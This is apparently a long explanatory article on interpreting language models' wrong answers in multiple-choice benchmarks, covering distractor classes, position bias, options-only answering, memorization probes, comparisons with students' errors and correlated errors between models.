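Partial truths made up the largest share of this model's errors and out-of-scope options the smallest, but the model chose partial truths only about as often as chance would predict and out-of-scope options about 1.5 times as often. It had 40 opportunities to choose an out-of-scope option, each with a one-in-three chance, so the expected count was about 13, with a typical variation of about 3 in either direction. The actual count was 20, which is fairly good evidence of a real preference.

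The calculation has to exclude items that the model got right. The items missed by a model that struggles mainly with reading will have different distractors from those missed by a model that struggles mainly with arithmetic, so the two models' error shares would differ even if both picked their wrong answers at random. STARC largely avoids this problem because every item has one distractor of each type, so each type's expected share is always a third.

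Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used a baseline of this kind in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*. Their benchmark tests whether models can interpret short videos of young children and the people around them. Some questions ask how one person responded to another's action. Each of these questions has one distractor that a person wrote and two that a language model generated, so random choice among the wrong options would put 33.3% of errors on the human-written one. The 17 models made 7,645 errors on 896 questions, and chose the human-written distractor in 22.1% of them.

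The two generated distractors together took the remaining 77.9%, an average of 39.0% each, which is 1.8 times the human-written distractor's share. The difference is too large to be chance. Even if all 17 models had made identical choices, leaving only 896 independent observations, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

These classes record who wrote an option, not what error leads to it, so the result doesn't identify a weakness in the models. It could arise because the generated distractors describe more plausible reactions, or because some are defensible answers, although people answered 94% of these questions correctly. Huynh and colleagues also found that models from the same family as the generator, Qwen, didn't avoid its distractors. The human-written options drew 21.0% of the Qwen models' errors and 22.9% of the other models' errors.

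### Statistical models of the choice

Even with equal numbers of distractors in each class, error shares can change with ability. Bock's nominal response model, which can test whether one wrong answer ranks above another, also shows how. It gives each option k a popularity c_k and a slope a_k for how its appeal changes with ability θ. Among test-takers who answer wrongly, the key drops out, and the probability of choosing distractor k is

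P(k | wrong, θ) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_h exp(a_h θ + c_h),

where the sum now runs over the distractors only.

Suppose an item has two equally popular distractors with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The first distractor would account for 27% of the errors among test-takers with an ability of −1, and 73% among those with an ability of +1. If many items followed this pattern, a weak model and a strong one would have very different error shares, and a tester might conclude that they solve problems differently. It would be fairer to compare the strong model with people of the same ability.

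*Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Haberman, Liu and Lee, 2019) compared Bock's model with two alternatives on data from an international language exam. One alternative assumes that, among test-takers who answer a question wrongly, the choice of distractor is unrelated to proficiency.

#### Cognitive diagnosis models

The nominal response model places everyone on a single scale, so it can't identify which error someone made. Cognitive diagnosis models instead describe each test-taker by the skills they have and lack. Early versions for multiple-choice tests scored answers only as right or wrong. De la Torre's 2009 MC-DINA model was the first to analyse the options themselves, according to Chiu, Köhn and Wang in *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification*.

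The tester begins by listing the skills behind each option. The key to the coat item needs two: treating a percentage as a share, and taking that share of the right price. The $75 option needs only the first. The model then sorts test-takers into groups by the most advanced option their skills support, and estimates how often each group chooses each option. In the notation of RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, an item has probabilities

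P(X = k | η = l) = p_kl,

where X is the chosen option and η the group, and the probabilities for each group add up to 1. For the coat, they might be:

| Skills | $80 (key) | $75 | $85 | $45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Treats percentages as shares, but of the wrong price | 15% | 70% | 8% | 7% |
| Neither | 15% | 20% | 45% | 20% |

If the groups are equally large, someone who chose $75 has a 74% chance of being in the middle group (70 / 95). The model repeats this calculation over the whole test, so one lucky guess or slip has little effect on the result. Elbulok adapted the model to estimate misconceptions and partial skills together, building on Lee and Corter's 2011 finding that including specific wrong answers made diagnoses more accurate.

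These models need many test-takers. The table has nine probabilities to estimate, since the fourth figure in each row follows from the other three. A 30-item test would have 270, but a single language model gives only 30 answers. Asking the same model again doesn't solve this, because its repeated answers don't come from test-takers with different skills.

A researcher could estimate the probabilities from students and apply them to the language model, but this assumes that the model makes mistakes for the same reasons as students. The researcher could also pool many language models, but these often agree on wrong options and so provide less information than the same number of independent test-takers. For a single model, it is usually simpler to write many items that offer the same error and count how often the model makes it.

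### Preferences for a position or a letter

A student who is guessing may favour option C. Language models can have much stronger preferences for certain positions, and these can look like a preference for one class of distractor. If a test writer tends to put partial truths second, a model that favours the second option will seem to have trouble with partial truths.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of answer position by giving models the whole of MMLU four times, once with every correct answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

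| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. GPT-5.2, however, had its largest gap when it reasoned after five examples. Its gap with step-by-step reasoning was 20.8 points in Chinese, against 3.6 in English. Examples in the prompt can also create a preference, as they did with DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because the keys in those examples are unevenly spread over the letters.

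The position of the key can distort an analysis of a model's errors even when it hardly affects the model's score. If a model averages 85% and its accuracy varies from 81% to 89% with the key's position, its error rate varies from 19% to 11%. Many of its wrong answers then depend on where the key was placed.

When A is the first option, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Reversing the labels, so that the first option is D and the last is A, separates the two. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) describes a similar test with long lists of numbered candidates, some with 160 entries. The models still tended to choose from near the front when the numbering was reversed, so position mattered more than the label. *GYROval* (2026) cites contrary evidence for ordinary multiple-choice items, including a preference for "A" in 43 models that persisted when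 researchers randomized the order of the options. The length of the lists may explain the disagreement.

A tester who only wants to study errors doesn't have to determine whether a model prefers certain positions or certain letters. Rotating four options through four orders puts each option at every position and next to every letter once, so both preferences average out. *GYROval* calls this the only workable remedy when a tester can see a model's text but not its probabilities. Rotation also helps the tester interpret individual choices. If a model picks the same partial truth in all four orders, it is responding to the option's content, but if it always picks the second option, the tester can't use those choices to study how it handles partial truths.

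### Answering from the options alone

A model can also choose an answer from the options alone, without using the question. Chandak and colleagues report that their small model, which learned to pick correct options without seeing any questions, did better on some newer tests than on MMLU. It scored 83% on the revised TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors. Options seem to become easier to tell from the key as a language model writes more of them.

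Larger models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options from three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

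The researchers then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the model used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the key and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong option.

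That last figure matters for diagnosing errors because a model that infers the wrong question may answer that question correctly and choose a distractor. The distractor then looks like a partial truth that the model mistook for the answer. This happens when the model isn't shown the question, but nobody has shown how often it happens when the model is. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found wide gaps between the two conditions on ARC and MMLU, so the models evidently use the question most of the time.

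A tester can still use the choices a model makes from the options alone as a second baseline. If the model chooses a distractor on 40% of items without the question and on 10% with it, the model is using the question to rule out the distractor. If the figure stays at 40%, the error probably isn't a misreading of the question. Berzak and colleagues similarly learned a good deal about STARC's classes by removing the passage.

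Sometimes the tester can repair the item. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine, the correct answer, with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. *BenchMarker* (2026) automates the search for such items. Three models answer from the options alone and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original. Items that models can solve without recovering the question are more worrying.

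### Memorized keys and "none of the others"

Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include an item and its key. The model could then choose the key from memory without solving the item. Items answered this way don't appear among the model's errors, which changes the share of each error type. If the training data included a test's reading items but not its mathematics items, the share of execution errors would rise even though the model's arithmetic was no worse.

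Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to detect this by replacing the key with "None of the other answers". A model can't recognize the original key when it is missing, so it has to reject every other option to answer correctly. They tested 16 models on MMLU and on UNED-Access 2024, a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. The table shows some of the English results, with the loss in accuracy as a percentage of the original.

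| Model | Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | UNED-Access | 60% | 54% | 10% |
| o3-mini | MMLU | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | 66% | 9% | 86% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | UNED-Access | 40% | 3% | 92.5% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the losses largely to memorization, mainly because models lost more accuracy on the public MMLU (57% on average, in English) than on the private questions (50%). But models still lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which they can't have memorized because nobody had published them. Memorization should also have caused larger losses in each test's original language, yet the average loss was slightly greater in translation on both tests.

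Several models also scored far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model that could no longer rely on memorized answers would only be reduced to guessing, so something else must have made GPT-3.5 Turbo avoid the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this happens because exams often include that option but it is seldom correct.

Some of the new keys may also have been wrong. If "Water froze in it and expanded" is removed from the burst-pipe item, the temperature falling to −8°C becomes a good answer, and "none of the others" is false. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) estimate in *WiCkeD* that about 20% of MMLU's items ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept 95% of MMLU, so they must have included many such items and counted some defensible answers as errors.

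#### Changing the key or a distractor

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, excluding questions without a single exact answer. Accuracy still fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the key. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the option replaced a distractor instead, scores stayed close to the original. The losses therefore come from having to choose the option, not from its presence.

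People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. This loss of about a third is within the range for language models, and memorization of the exam presumably does not explain it in the students.

Training can remove much of the difficulty. After training on questions with this option, Llama 3 8B chose it correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained only on ordinary questions. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary questions, so the gain didn't come from better knowledge of the subjects, and part of the original loss came from a tendency to avoid the option. The retrained model may choose it too often, however, because accuracy when the option was a distractor fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

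*WiCkeD* replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which is therefore sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a distractor. Elhady and colleagues left unchanged the items that ask for the best answer. Across 18 open models, accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 percentage points. If "None of the above" was correct on a quarter of the items and did no harm on the rest, the loss on that quarter would be almost 50 points. On MMLU and related tests, the average loss was 5.2 points with step-by-step reasoning and 5.6 without it, but several models trained to reason or follow instructions lost less than 3 points when they reasoned.

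#### When the instructions force a choice

Some models choose a wrong option because they have to choose something. In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option. GPT-4o objected or gave the correct sum on only 6.7% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-405B on 54.7%, although both models could certainly add. Fourteen of the 50 people who took a similar quiz also missed every trick question.

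Training to follow instructions seems to be part of the reason models choose wrong options in these items. Across the test conditions, Qwen-Math-7B rejected the wrong options 96.5% of the time, while the version with instruction training did so only 8% of the time. In items like these, a wrong choice is evidence that the model is following instructions, and a tester would be wrong to record it as an execution error.

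All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models may reject wrong options much more reliably, but testers analysing their errors should still check whether they do.

### An audit of four benchmarks

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, combined several of these tests. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed them in three ways: hiding the words of the question, replacing the key with "No Answer", and replacing the distractors with names of cities. The table gives the average accuracy of three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

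| Benchmark | Unchanged | Question hidden | Key replaced by "No Answer" | Distractors replaced by cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 40.8% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 32.4% | 99.1% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 17.1% | 98.6% |

Wrong choices on CommonsenseQA are the safest to interpret here, because the models did very poorly without the question. They did fairly well without it on HellaSwag, so a wrong choice there may reflect how the options read more than a misunderstanding of the scene.

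Nearly all the errors disappeared when the distractors were cities. This confirms that the models' mistakes depended on the content of the distractors, which any diagnosis based on the chosen option has to assume. It doesn't show that the models knew the answers, because if a question is about enzymes and three of the options are Lisbon, Osaka and Quito, a model can pick the fourth by topic alone.

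Song and Park examined 30 items that models still got wrong. Fifteen were negated questions, which made the cities correct answers, since Lisbon, for example, is also "not an enzyme". In another six, mostly about places, a city happened to be a plausible answer. The other nine appeared to be faulty: three had wrong keys, three had ambiguous stories, two were badly specified, and one had a fraction that software had turned into a date.

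However, the city test misses most faulty items. Of 373 MMLU questions that experts had already reviewed, nine were faulty. The test flagged two of those nine and no other questions.

### Checking a diagnosis

Suppose a model chooses $75 for the coat. A tester can compare two explanations by changing the item:

| Change | If the model takes the percentage of the wrong price | If something about the options drew it to $75 |
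|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | It chooses $75 in every order. | It may choose another option. |
| Remove the question | It has no special preference for $75. | It may still choose $75. |
| Ask for a free answer | It writes $75. | It probably writes $80 or another price. |
| Write a similar item with new numbers | It chooses the corresponding distractor. | It chooses that distractor about as often as chance would predict. |

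The free answer is the most informative, because the model has to produce the error itself. In a test on mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that multiple-choice results agreed poorly with direct marking of free answers, scoring 0.26 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but couldn't produce the answer. Free answers don't work for items that depend on their options, such as "Which of these best describes the poem?"

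If a test has to keep its options, the tester can ask the model to explain its choice. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are forms of. It chooses "fuel", but its explanation calls all three forms of energy. Without the explanation, a tester would record a gap in knowledge that may not exist. Explanations do not always accurately describe what a model did, but they carry information. In the options-only experiment, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.

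Repetition across items can be tested with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gets five percentage items wrong, each with three distractors, and four times chooses the one that comes from using the wrong price. If it were picking wrong options at random, the probability of four or more such choices would be

5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 0.045.

This result is decent evidence for one error that the tester suspected in advance. A tester who searched for twenty different errors this way would expect about one to match by chance, and should write five new items before believing the result.

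## What language models' wrong choices have shown

With labelled distractors, a researcher can count how often language models make each kind of error and check whether people make the same errors. Tang and colleagues used ESTBook mainly to count models' errors by kind. Most of the evidence comparing models with people comes from studies that compare the options chosen without classifying them. These studies can show that a model and a student picked the same wrong answer, but not that they made the same mistake.

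### ESTBook's scores

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4V, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, Qwen-VL-Max and Llama 4 Scout. They used three kinds of prompt: five solved examples, an instruction to reason step by step, and a "tree-of-thought" instruction to explore several lines of reasoning and choose the best. Five students who had recently prepared for at least one of the exams also took the tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and for GPT-5 on six of the 29 question types.

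| Question type | Students | GPT-5, solved examples | GPT-5, step by step | GPT-5, tree of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL listening, facts | 93.1 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| GRE reading comprehension | 70.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 81.5 |
| SAT algebra | 55.1 | 31.7 | 53.2 | 76.1 |
| GMAT problem solving | 73.7 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| GMAT data sufficiency | 52.0 | 13.5 | 32.4 | 40.8 |
| GMAT integrated reasoning | 59.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 20.3 |

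The lowest scores probably don't measure reasoning alone. Data sufficiency questions always have the same five options, so guessing would give 20%, yet all six models scored between 9.0% and 14.8% with solved examples. The settings may partly explain this. Tang and colleagues report that in all their experiments they limited replies to 2,048 tokens and ended each reply at the first line break, which would cut off many solutions before the answer. Their list of settings may be inaccurate, though, because it gives one value for the randomness of the replies and the main test used five. If unfinished replies counted as errors, those errors are not evidence about distractors.

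### Where the solutions failed

To locate the failures, Tang and colleagues divided the work on each question into three steps and scored each step separately. They scored each step as if the model had the earlier ones right, so earlier mistakes did not affect the score. The last column of the table names the kind of distractor that was most misleading at the middle step in a separate test.

| Task type | The three steps | Trap at the middle step |
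|---|---|---|
| Grammar and sentence structure | Parse the sentence, match it to a rule, predict the missing part | Partial truth that sounds natural but breaks the sentence's logic |
| Word meaning | Parse the meaning, find what limits it, settle the answer | Partial truth that ignores a restriction such as "unless" |
| Charts and tables | Set the goal, read the data, analyse them | Out-of-scope option or execution error based on the wrong row or column |
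| Calculation | Model the problem, write the equation, compute | Execution error from an incomplete equation |
| Finding evidence | Identify what the question asks, find the passage, extract the answer | Partial truth that combines words from the text into an unsupported conclusion |
| Comparison and inference | Identify what to compare, apply the conditions, evaluate | Out-of-scope option that needs an unstated assumption |

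The models did best at the first step, where they scored up to 97%. At the middle step they scored 51% to 65% on reading charts and tables, not much better than their 49% to 56% on writing equations. Their scores at the last step were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than at the first in every task type.

These scores are hard to compare because Tang and colleagues marked each step differently. At the first step, the model usually had to name a category, such as "probability", which was either right or wrong. At the middle step of a reading question, the score was the overlap between the sentences the model picked and those in the reference solution. A model that picked the right sentence and one more would score 50%, even though it had found the evidence. At the last step, software compared the meaning of the model's answer with the reference, and a wrong conclusion in similar words could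 earn most of the marks. The middle step's scores may therefore be low partly because its marking was strict.

### Accepting or rejecting a distractor

In the separate test, Tang and colleagues showed a model the wrong options with a rationale and asked it to accept or reject each one, giving it zero for any distractor it accepted. They describe the results as "V-shaped", with good scores at the first and last steps and a sharp drop in the middle. But when the models solved questions themselves, the last step was also much weaker than the first, so the V shape may be specific to this test.

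They describe the traps without reporting how often the models accepted each class of distractor, or how many distractors of each class the models saw, so nobody can compare the choices with chance. The list of traps includes no direct contradictions. The models may have rejected them easily, or the benchmark may contain few of them. The list also uses the class names loosely. It counts unsupported conclusions as partial truths, but by the benchmark's own definitions they would be out of scope, even if they borrow words from the text.

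Some individual errors do fit the description. In one listening question, a speaker gives several benefits of expanding a city park, and the test-taker must identify the main one. Qwen and GPT-4V answered "noise reduction", which the speaker mentions first. The correct answer was "community wellness", which the speaker develops later. Another question asks for the structure of a passage that introduces a phenomenon, criticizes one explanation and proposes another. Llama and Qwen chose options that covered only the first half. Both errors are partial truths, but Tang and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

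#### A model that rejects everything

The description of the test mentions only wrong options. If the test had no correct ones, a model could get full marks by rejecting everything. Suppose one model rejects 85 of 100 wrong options and accepts 90 of 100 correct ones, while another rejects all 200. The second model scores higher on the wrong options alone, 100% to 85%, but the first scores higher when the two rates are averaged, 87.5% to 50%. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would look easy to mislead on wrong options alone, although it might accept correct ones just as readily.

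The content of the rationale also matters. For the $75 coat, it could be an argument for the option ("25% of $60 is $15, and $60 plus $15 is $75"), in which case a model that accepts the option may have been persuaded. It could also be an explanation of the error ("this takes 25% of the wrong price"), in which case the model has accepted the option despite a plain statement that it is wrong. Tang and colleagues don't give the wording, but they write about models justifying distractors, which suggests that the rationales were arguments.

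#### Are solving and rejecting independent?

Tang and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve questions and the ability to reject distractors are independent, because models that did well at solving often did badly at rejecting. But a lower average on one test doesn't show independence. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions and rejects the distractor on 60. These totals are compatible with very different results:

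| | If the abilities are independent | If they are closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the question and rejects the distractor | 48 | 60 |
| Solves the question but accepts the distractor | 32 | 20 |
| Fails the question but rejects the distractor | 12 | 0 |
| Fails the question and accepts the distractor | 8 | 20 |

If the abilities are independent, the correlation between solving and rejecting is zero. In the last column it is 0.61, and the model never rejects a distractor on a question it can't solve. Telling these cases apart requires counts for the same questions in both tests, but Tang and colleagues compare only overall performance. Their results support the weaker claim that a model can solve a question and still accept a bad argument for a wrong answer to it, which would be a serious fault in a tutor.

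### Prompts aimed at the middle step

Tang and colleagues then wrote prompts to help with the middle step. For reading questions, the model had to quote the evidence before interpreting it. For grammar and vocabulary, it had to identify the sentence's structure first. For mathematics, it had to check each equation before calculating, and for charts and tables, it had to match the words of the question to rows and columns. They tried the prompts on GPT-4V, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in twelve question types. Some of the results were:

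| Question type | Model | Step by step | Targeted prompt | Tree of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAT integrated reasoning | GPT-5 | 16.0 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GRE numeric entry | GPT-5 | 33.9 | 62.1 | 48.2 |
| GRE reading comprehension | GPT-4V | 77.8 | 93.5 | 86.1 |
| SAT data analysis | GPT-5 | 78.2 | 87.0 | 90.7 |
| SAT algebra | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6 | 65.2 | 79.4 |

Every prompt designed for a model's supposed weakness beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, the general tree-of-thought prompt beat the targeted one in 9 of the 36 combinations of model and question type, including all three models on SAT data analysis.

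The most striking gain was on integrated reasoning, where GPT-5 went from far below the students' 59.2% to well above it, and the other two models improved almost as much. Evidently the models could already read the tables and do the arithmetic, so the original scores greatly understated their ability. Tang and colleagues believe the new prompt helped by making the models look up the right cells, but it may also have led to longer or better-formatted replies. A control prompt of similar length, without the instruction about rows and columns, could separate these explanations.

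Claude's reported gain on GRE text completion, from 61.0% to 76.7%, uses the wrong baseline. In the main results, 61.0% is Llama's score and Claude's is 75.5%, which makes Claude's gain 1.2 points instead of 15.7. GPT-4V's baseline for the same questions also differs from the main results, at 79.5% instead of 77.4%, and correcting it raises the gain from 4.7 points to 6.8.

Tang and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen on separate solution steps before training them on full solutions. Their table shows Llama's score on GRE numeric entry rising from 30.1% to 45.6%, a gain of 15.5 points, but their text gives the new score as 38.1%, which would be a gain of 8 points.

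More elaborate reasoning sometimes leads a model to a distractor. In one text completion question, the sentence contrasts the idea that innovation has accelerated with the actual pace of innovation since the Industrial Revolution. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model filled the blanks with "tempo" and "constant", which completes the contrast. With a tree-of-thought prompt, it considered each blank separately and chose "velocity" and "erratic". "Velocity" fits its blank, but the pair doesn't complete the contrast.

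### Do models choose the same wrong answers as students?

Even without classifying distractors by error, a researcher can check whether the ones that attract models also attract students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the answers of ten Llama and Qwen models with those of students on 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them chose the right answer.

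When the models chose a letter, 49.2% to 59.3% of their errors fell on the students' most common wrong answer. Random choice among three distractors would give 33.3%. In the Qwen family, the figure rose from 51.6% for the smallest model to 59.3% for the largest. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' text instead, the range for all ten models was only 38.7% to 43.7%. Qwen-72B's figure fell from 59.3% to 42.6%. A model can therefore look more or less like students depending on how the tester reads its answer. The two methods also produced errors on different sets of questions (Qwen-72B missed 435 by letter and 1,323 by text), which may account for some of the difference.

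A model can choose the students' favourite distractor more often without behaving more like a student. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors, so 46% of the students who answer wrongly choose the favourite (30 / 65). A model that always chose the favourite would match it perfectly but would not reproduce the variety of students' mistakes.

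Their "alignment score" should also be compared with random choice. It divides the popularity of the distractor the model chose by that of the students' favourite, so in this example the three distractors score 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and random choice would average 0.72. The models scored 0.73 to 0.80 when they chose letters, which is therefore further from perfect agreement than it seems.

#### Who chooses a distractor

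Strong and weak students often choose different distractors, so a model can match each distractor's overall popularity without matching the choices of each group. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models, up to GPT-5.5, on Cambridge English reading questions. Each model answered the questions once with an ordinary prompt and once each in the role of a weak, an average and a good student.

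For 502 items, the researchers knew how often people had chosen each option. When they pooled the models' answers, the distractor that the models chose most often was also the one people chose most often on 53.9% of items, compared with 34.9% for random choice (slightly above a third because of ties). Liu and colleagues' similar percentage is a different measure, based on the individual errors of one model.

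Chen and colleagues then tested whether the distractors that attracted low-scoring people also attracted low-scoring models, and found a correlation of only 0.086. The pool of models gives a test writer some idea of which distractors will be popular but almost no idea of which will separate weak readers from strong ones, so finding those still requires real test-takers.

Models told to act as a weak student were, on average, only 0.56 percentage points less accurate than when told to act as a good one, and just 8 of the 42 models scored in the expected order across the three roles. GPT-5.5 got 96.1% right as a weak student and 96.3% as a good one.

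Tang and colleagues found that their student testers did much worse on GRE questions as the official difficulty rose, while the models showed no clear decline. The comparison is rough because it included only five students, but it fits the evidence that models and people can choose the same distractor for different reasons.

Most of the errors in the pool came from weak models. With the ordinary prompt, on the full set of 793 questions, Qwen3-0.6B got about 416 wrong and GPT-5.5 only about 30. The results therefore describe small models better than leading ones. GPT-5.5's 30 errors are too few to measure a preference for one kind of distractor, since a share of one third would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Collecting 100 errors from GPT-5.5 would take about 2,600 questions of the same difficulty.

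### Do models share errors with one another?

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) compared 14 open models by giving them short stories in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese and asking which proverb fitted each story. Every item had three kinds of distractor: a proverb on the same theme, a proverb on a different theme but with a similar meaning as measured by software, and a random proverb.

In one story, a mathematics teacher checks the exam papers twice before handing them out. The correct answer is the proverb "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", which means to look before you leap. Four of the seven models that answered wrongly chose "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell", the option with a similar meaning but a different theme. It also suggests wisdom, but is not about caution.

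These classes describe how the researchers picked the proverbs, and the preferences among them were mostly small. Each class would get a third of the errors by chance. In Japanese, random proverbs got 30.1% of about 440 errors, which chance could produce. In Arabic they got 26.9%, a clearer difference because there were far more errors. (The Arabic shares total only 92.5%, and Haj Ahmed and Grissom don't explain the rest.) The strongest model on the Arabic test, Gemma 3 27B, chose the similar proverbs 16.2 points more often than the random ones. The smallest model had no such preference. A model apparently has to understand the options fairly well before the better distractors can mislead it more than the others.

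Haj Ahmed and Grissom also measured how often models chose the same wrong answer. For each item, they took the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular distractor, and they compared the average with 33%, the share if wrong answers were spread evenly. But random choices rarely spread evenly. If three models choose among three distractors at random, the most popular one gets 63% of their choices on average. The average is 56% with five models and 49% with ten.

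The table compares the reported figures with a rough chance level, based on the average number of models that got an item wrong.

| Language | Wrong models per item | Share expected by chance | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | About 4 | 0.59 | 0.616 |
| Arabic | About 6 | 0.54 | 0.652 |
| Amharic | About 10 | 0.49 | 0.527 |

This comparison is rough, because an exact baseline would use the number of wrong models on each item. The Japanese and Amharic results are only slightly above chance, so they are weak evidence of shared errors. On Amharic, even some large models strongly favoured certain answer positions, which could also produce agreement. The Arabic result is better evidence that the same proverbs misled the models.

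#### Agreement between pairs of models

Comparing models two at a time avoids this problem, because chance agreement doesn't depend on how many models are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers from two leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same distractor 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

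Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models built on the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, on the Hugging Face set, architecture and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

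High agreement doesn't require a common origin. If wrong models choose independently but all have the same preferences, two of them agree with probability

a = p₁² + p₂² + p₃²,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of wrong answers that go to each distractor. With equal shares, a is 33%. If one distractor gets 75% and the others get 15% and 10%, a is 60%, the same as on HELM. A single tempting option in each item would therefore be enough. This may also be why accurate models agree more, since they can rule out the weaker distractors and are left with the tempting one.

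Models may also choose the same "wrong" option because it is correct and the answer key marks it wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong, and in six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but they matter more for strong models, which make fewer real errors. When nearly all models choose the same distractor, it makes sense to check the item before looking for a shared weakness.

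Newer models leave fewer errors to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions right and only about 29 wrong. A comparison with another strong model could use only the questions that both missed. No study of shared errors covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't known whether their remaining errors overlap as much as those of the models studied.

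### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, and shared errors make this less reliable. If both models choose the same distractor, the marker counts a wrong answer as right. When the marker has no answer key and relies on its own answers, the score it gives is

judged accuracy = share of questions both get right + a × share both get wrong,

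where a is how often the models agree when both are wrong.

Suppose a marker gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks two other models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57 | 78 |
| Only the marked model right | 3 | 12 |
| Only the marker right | 23 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 17 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy if a is 60% | 67.2% | 82.8% |

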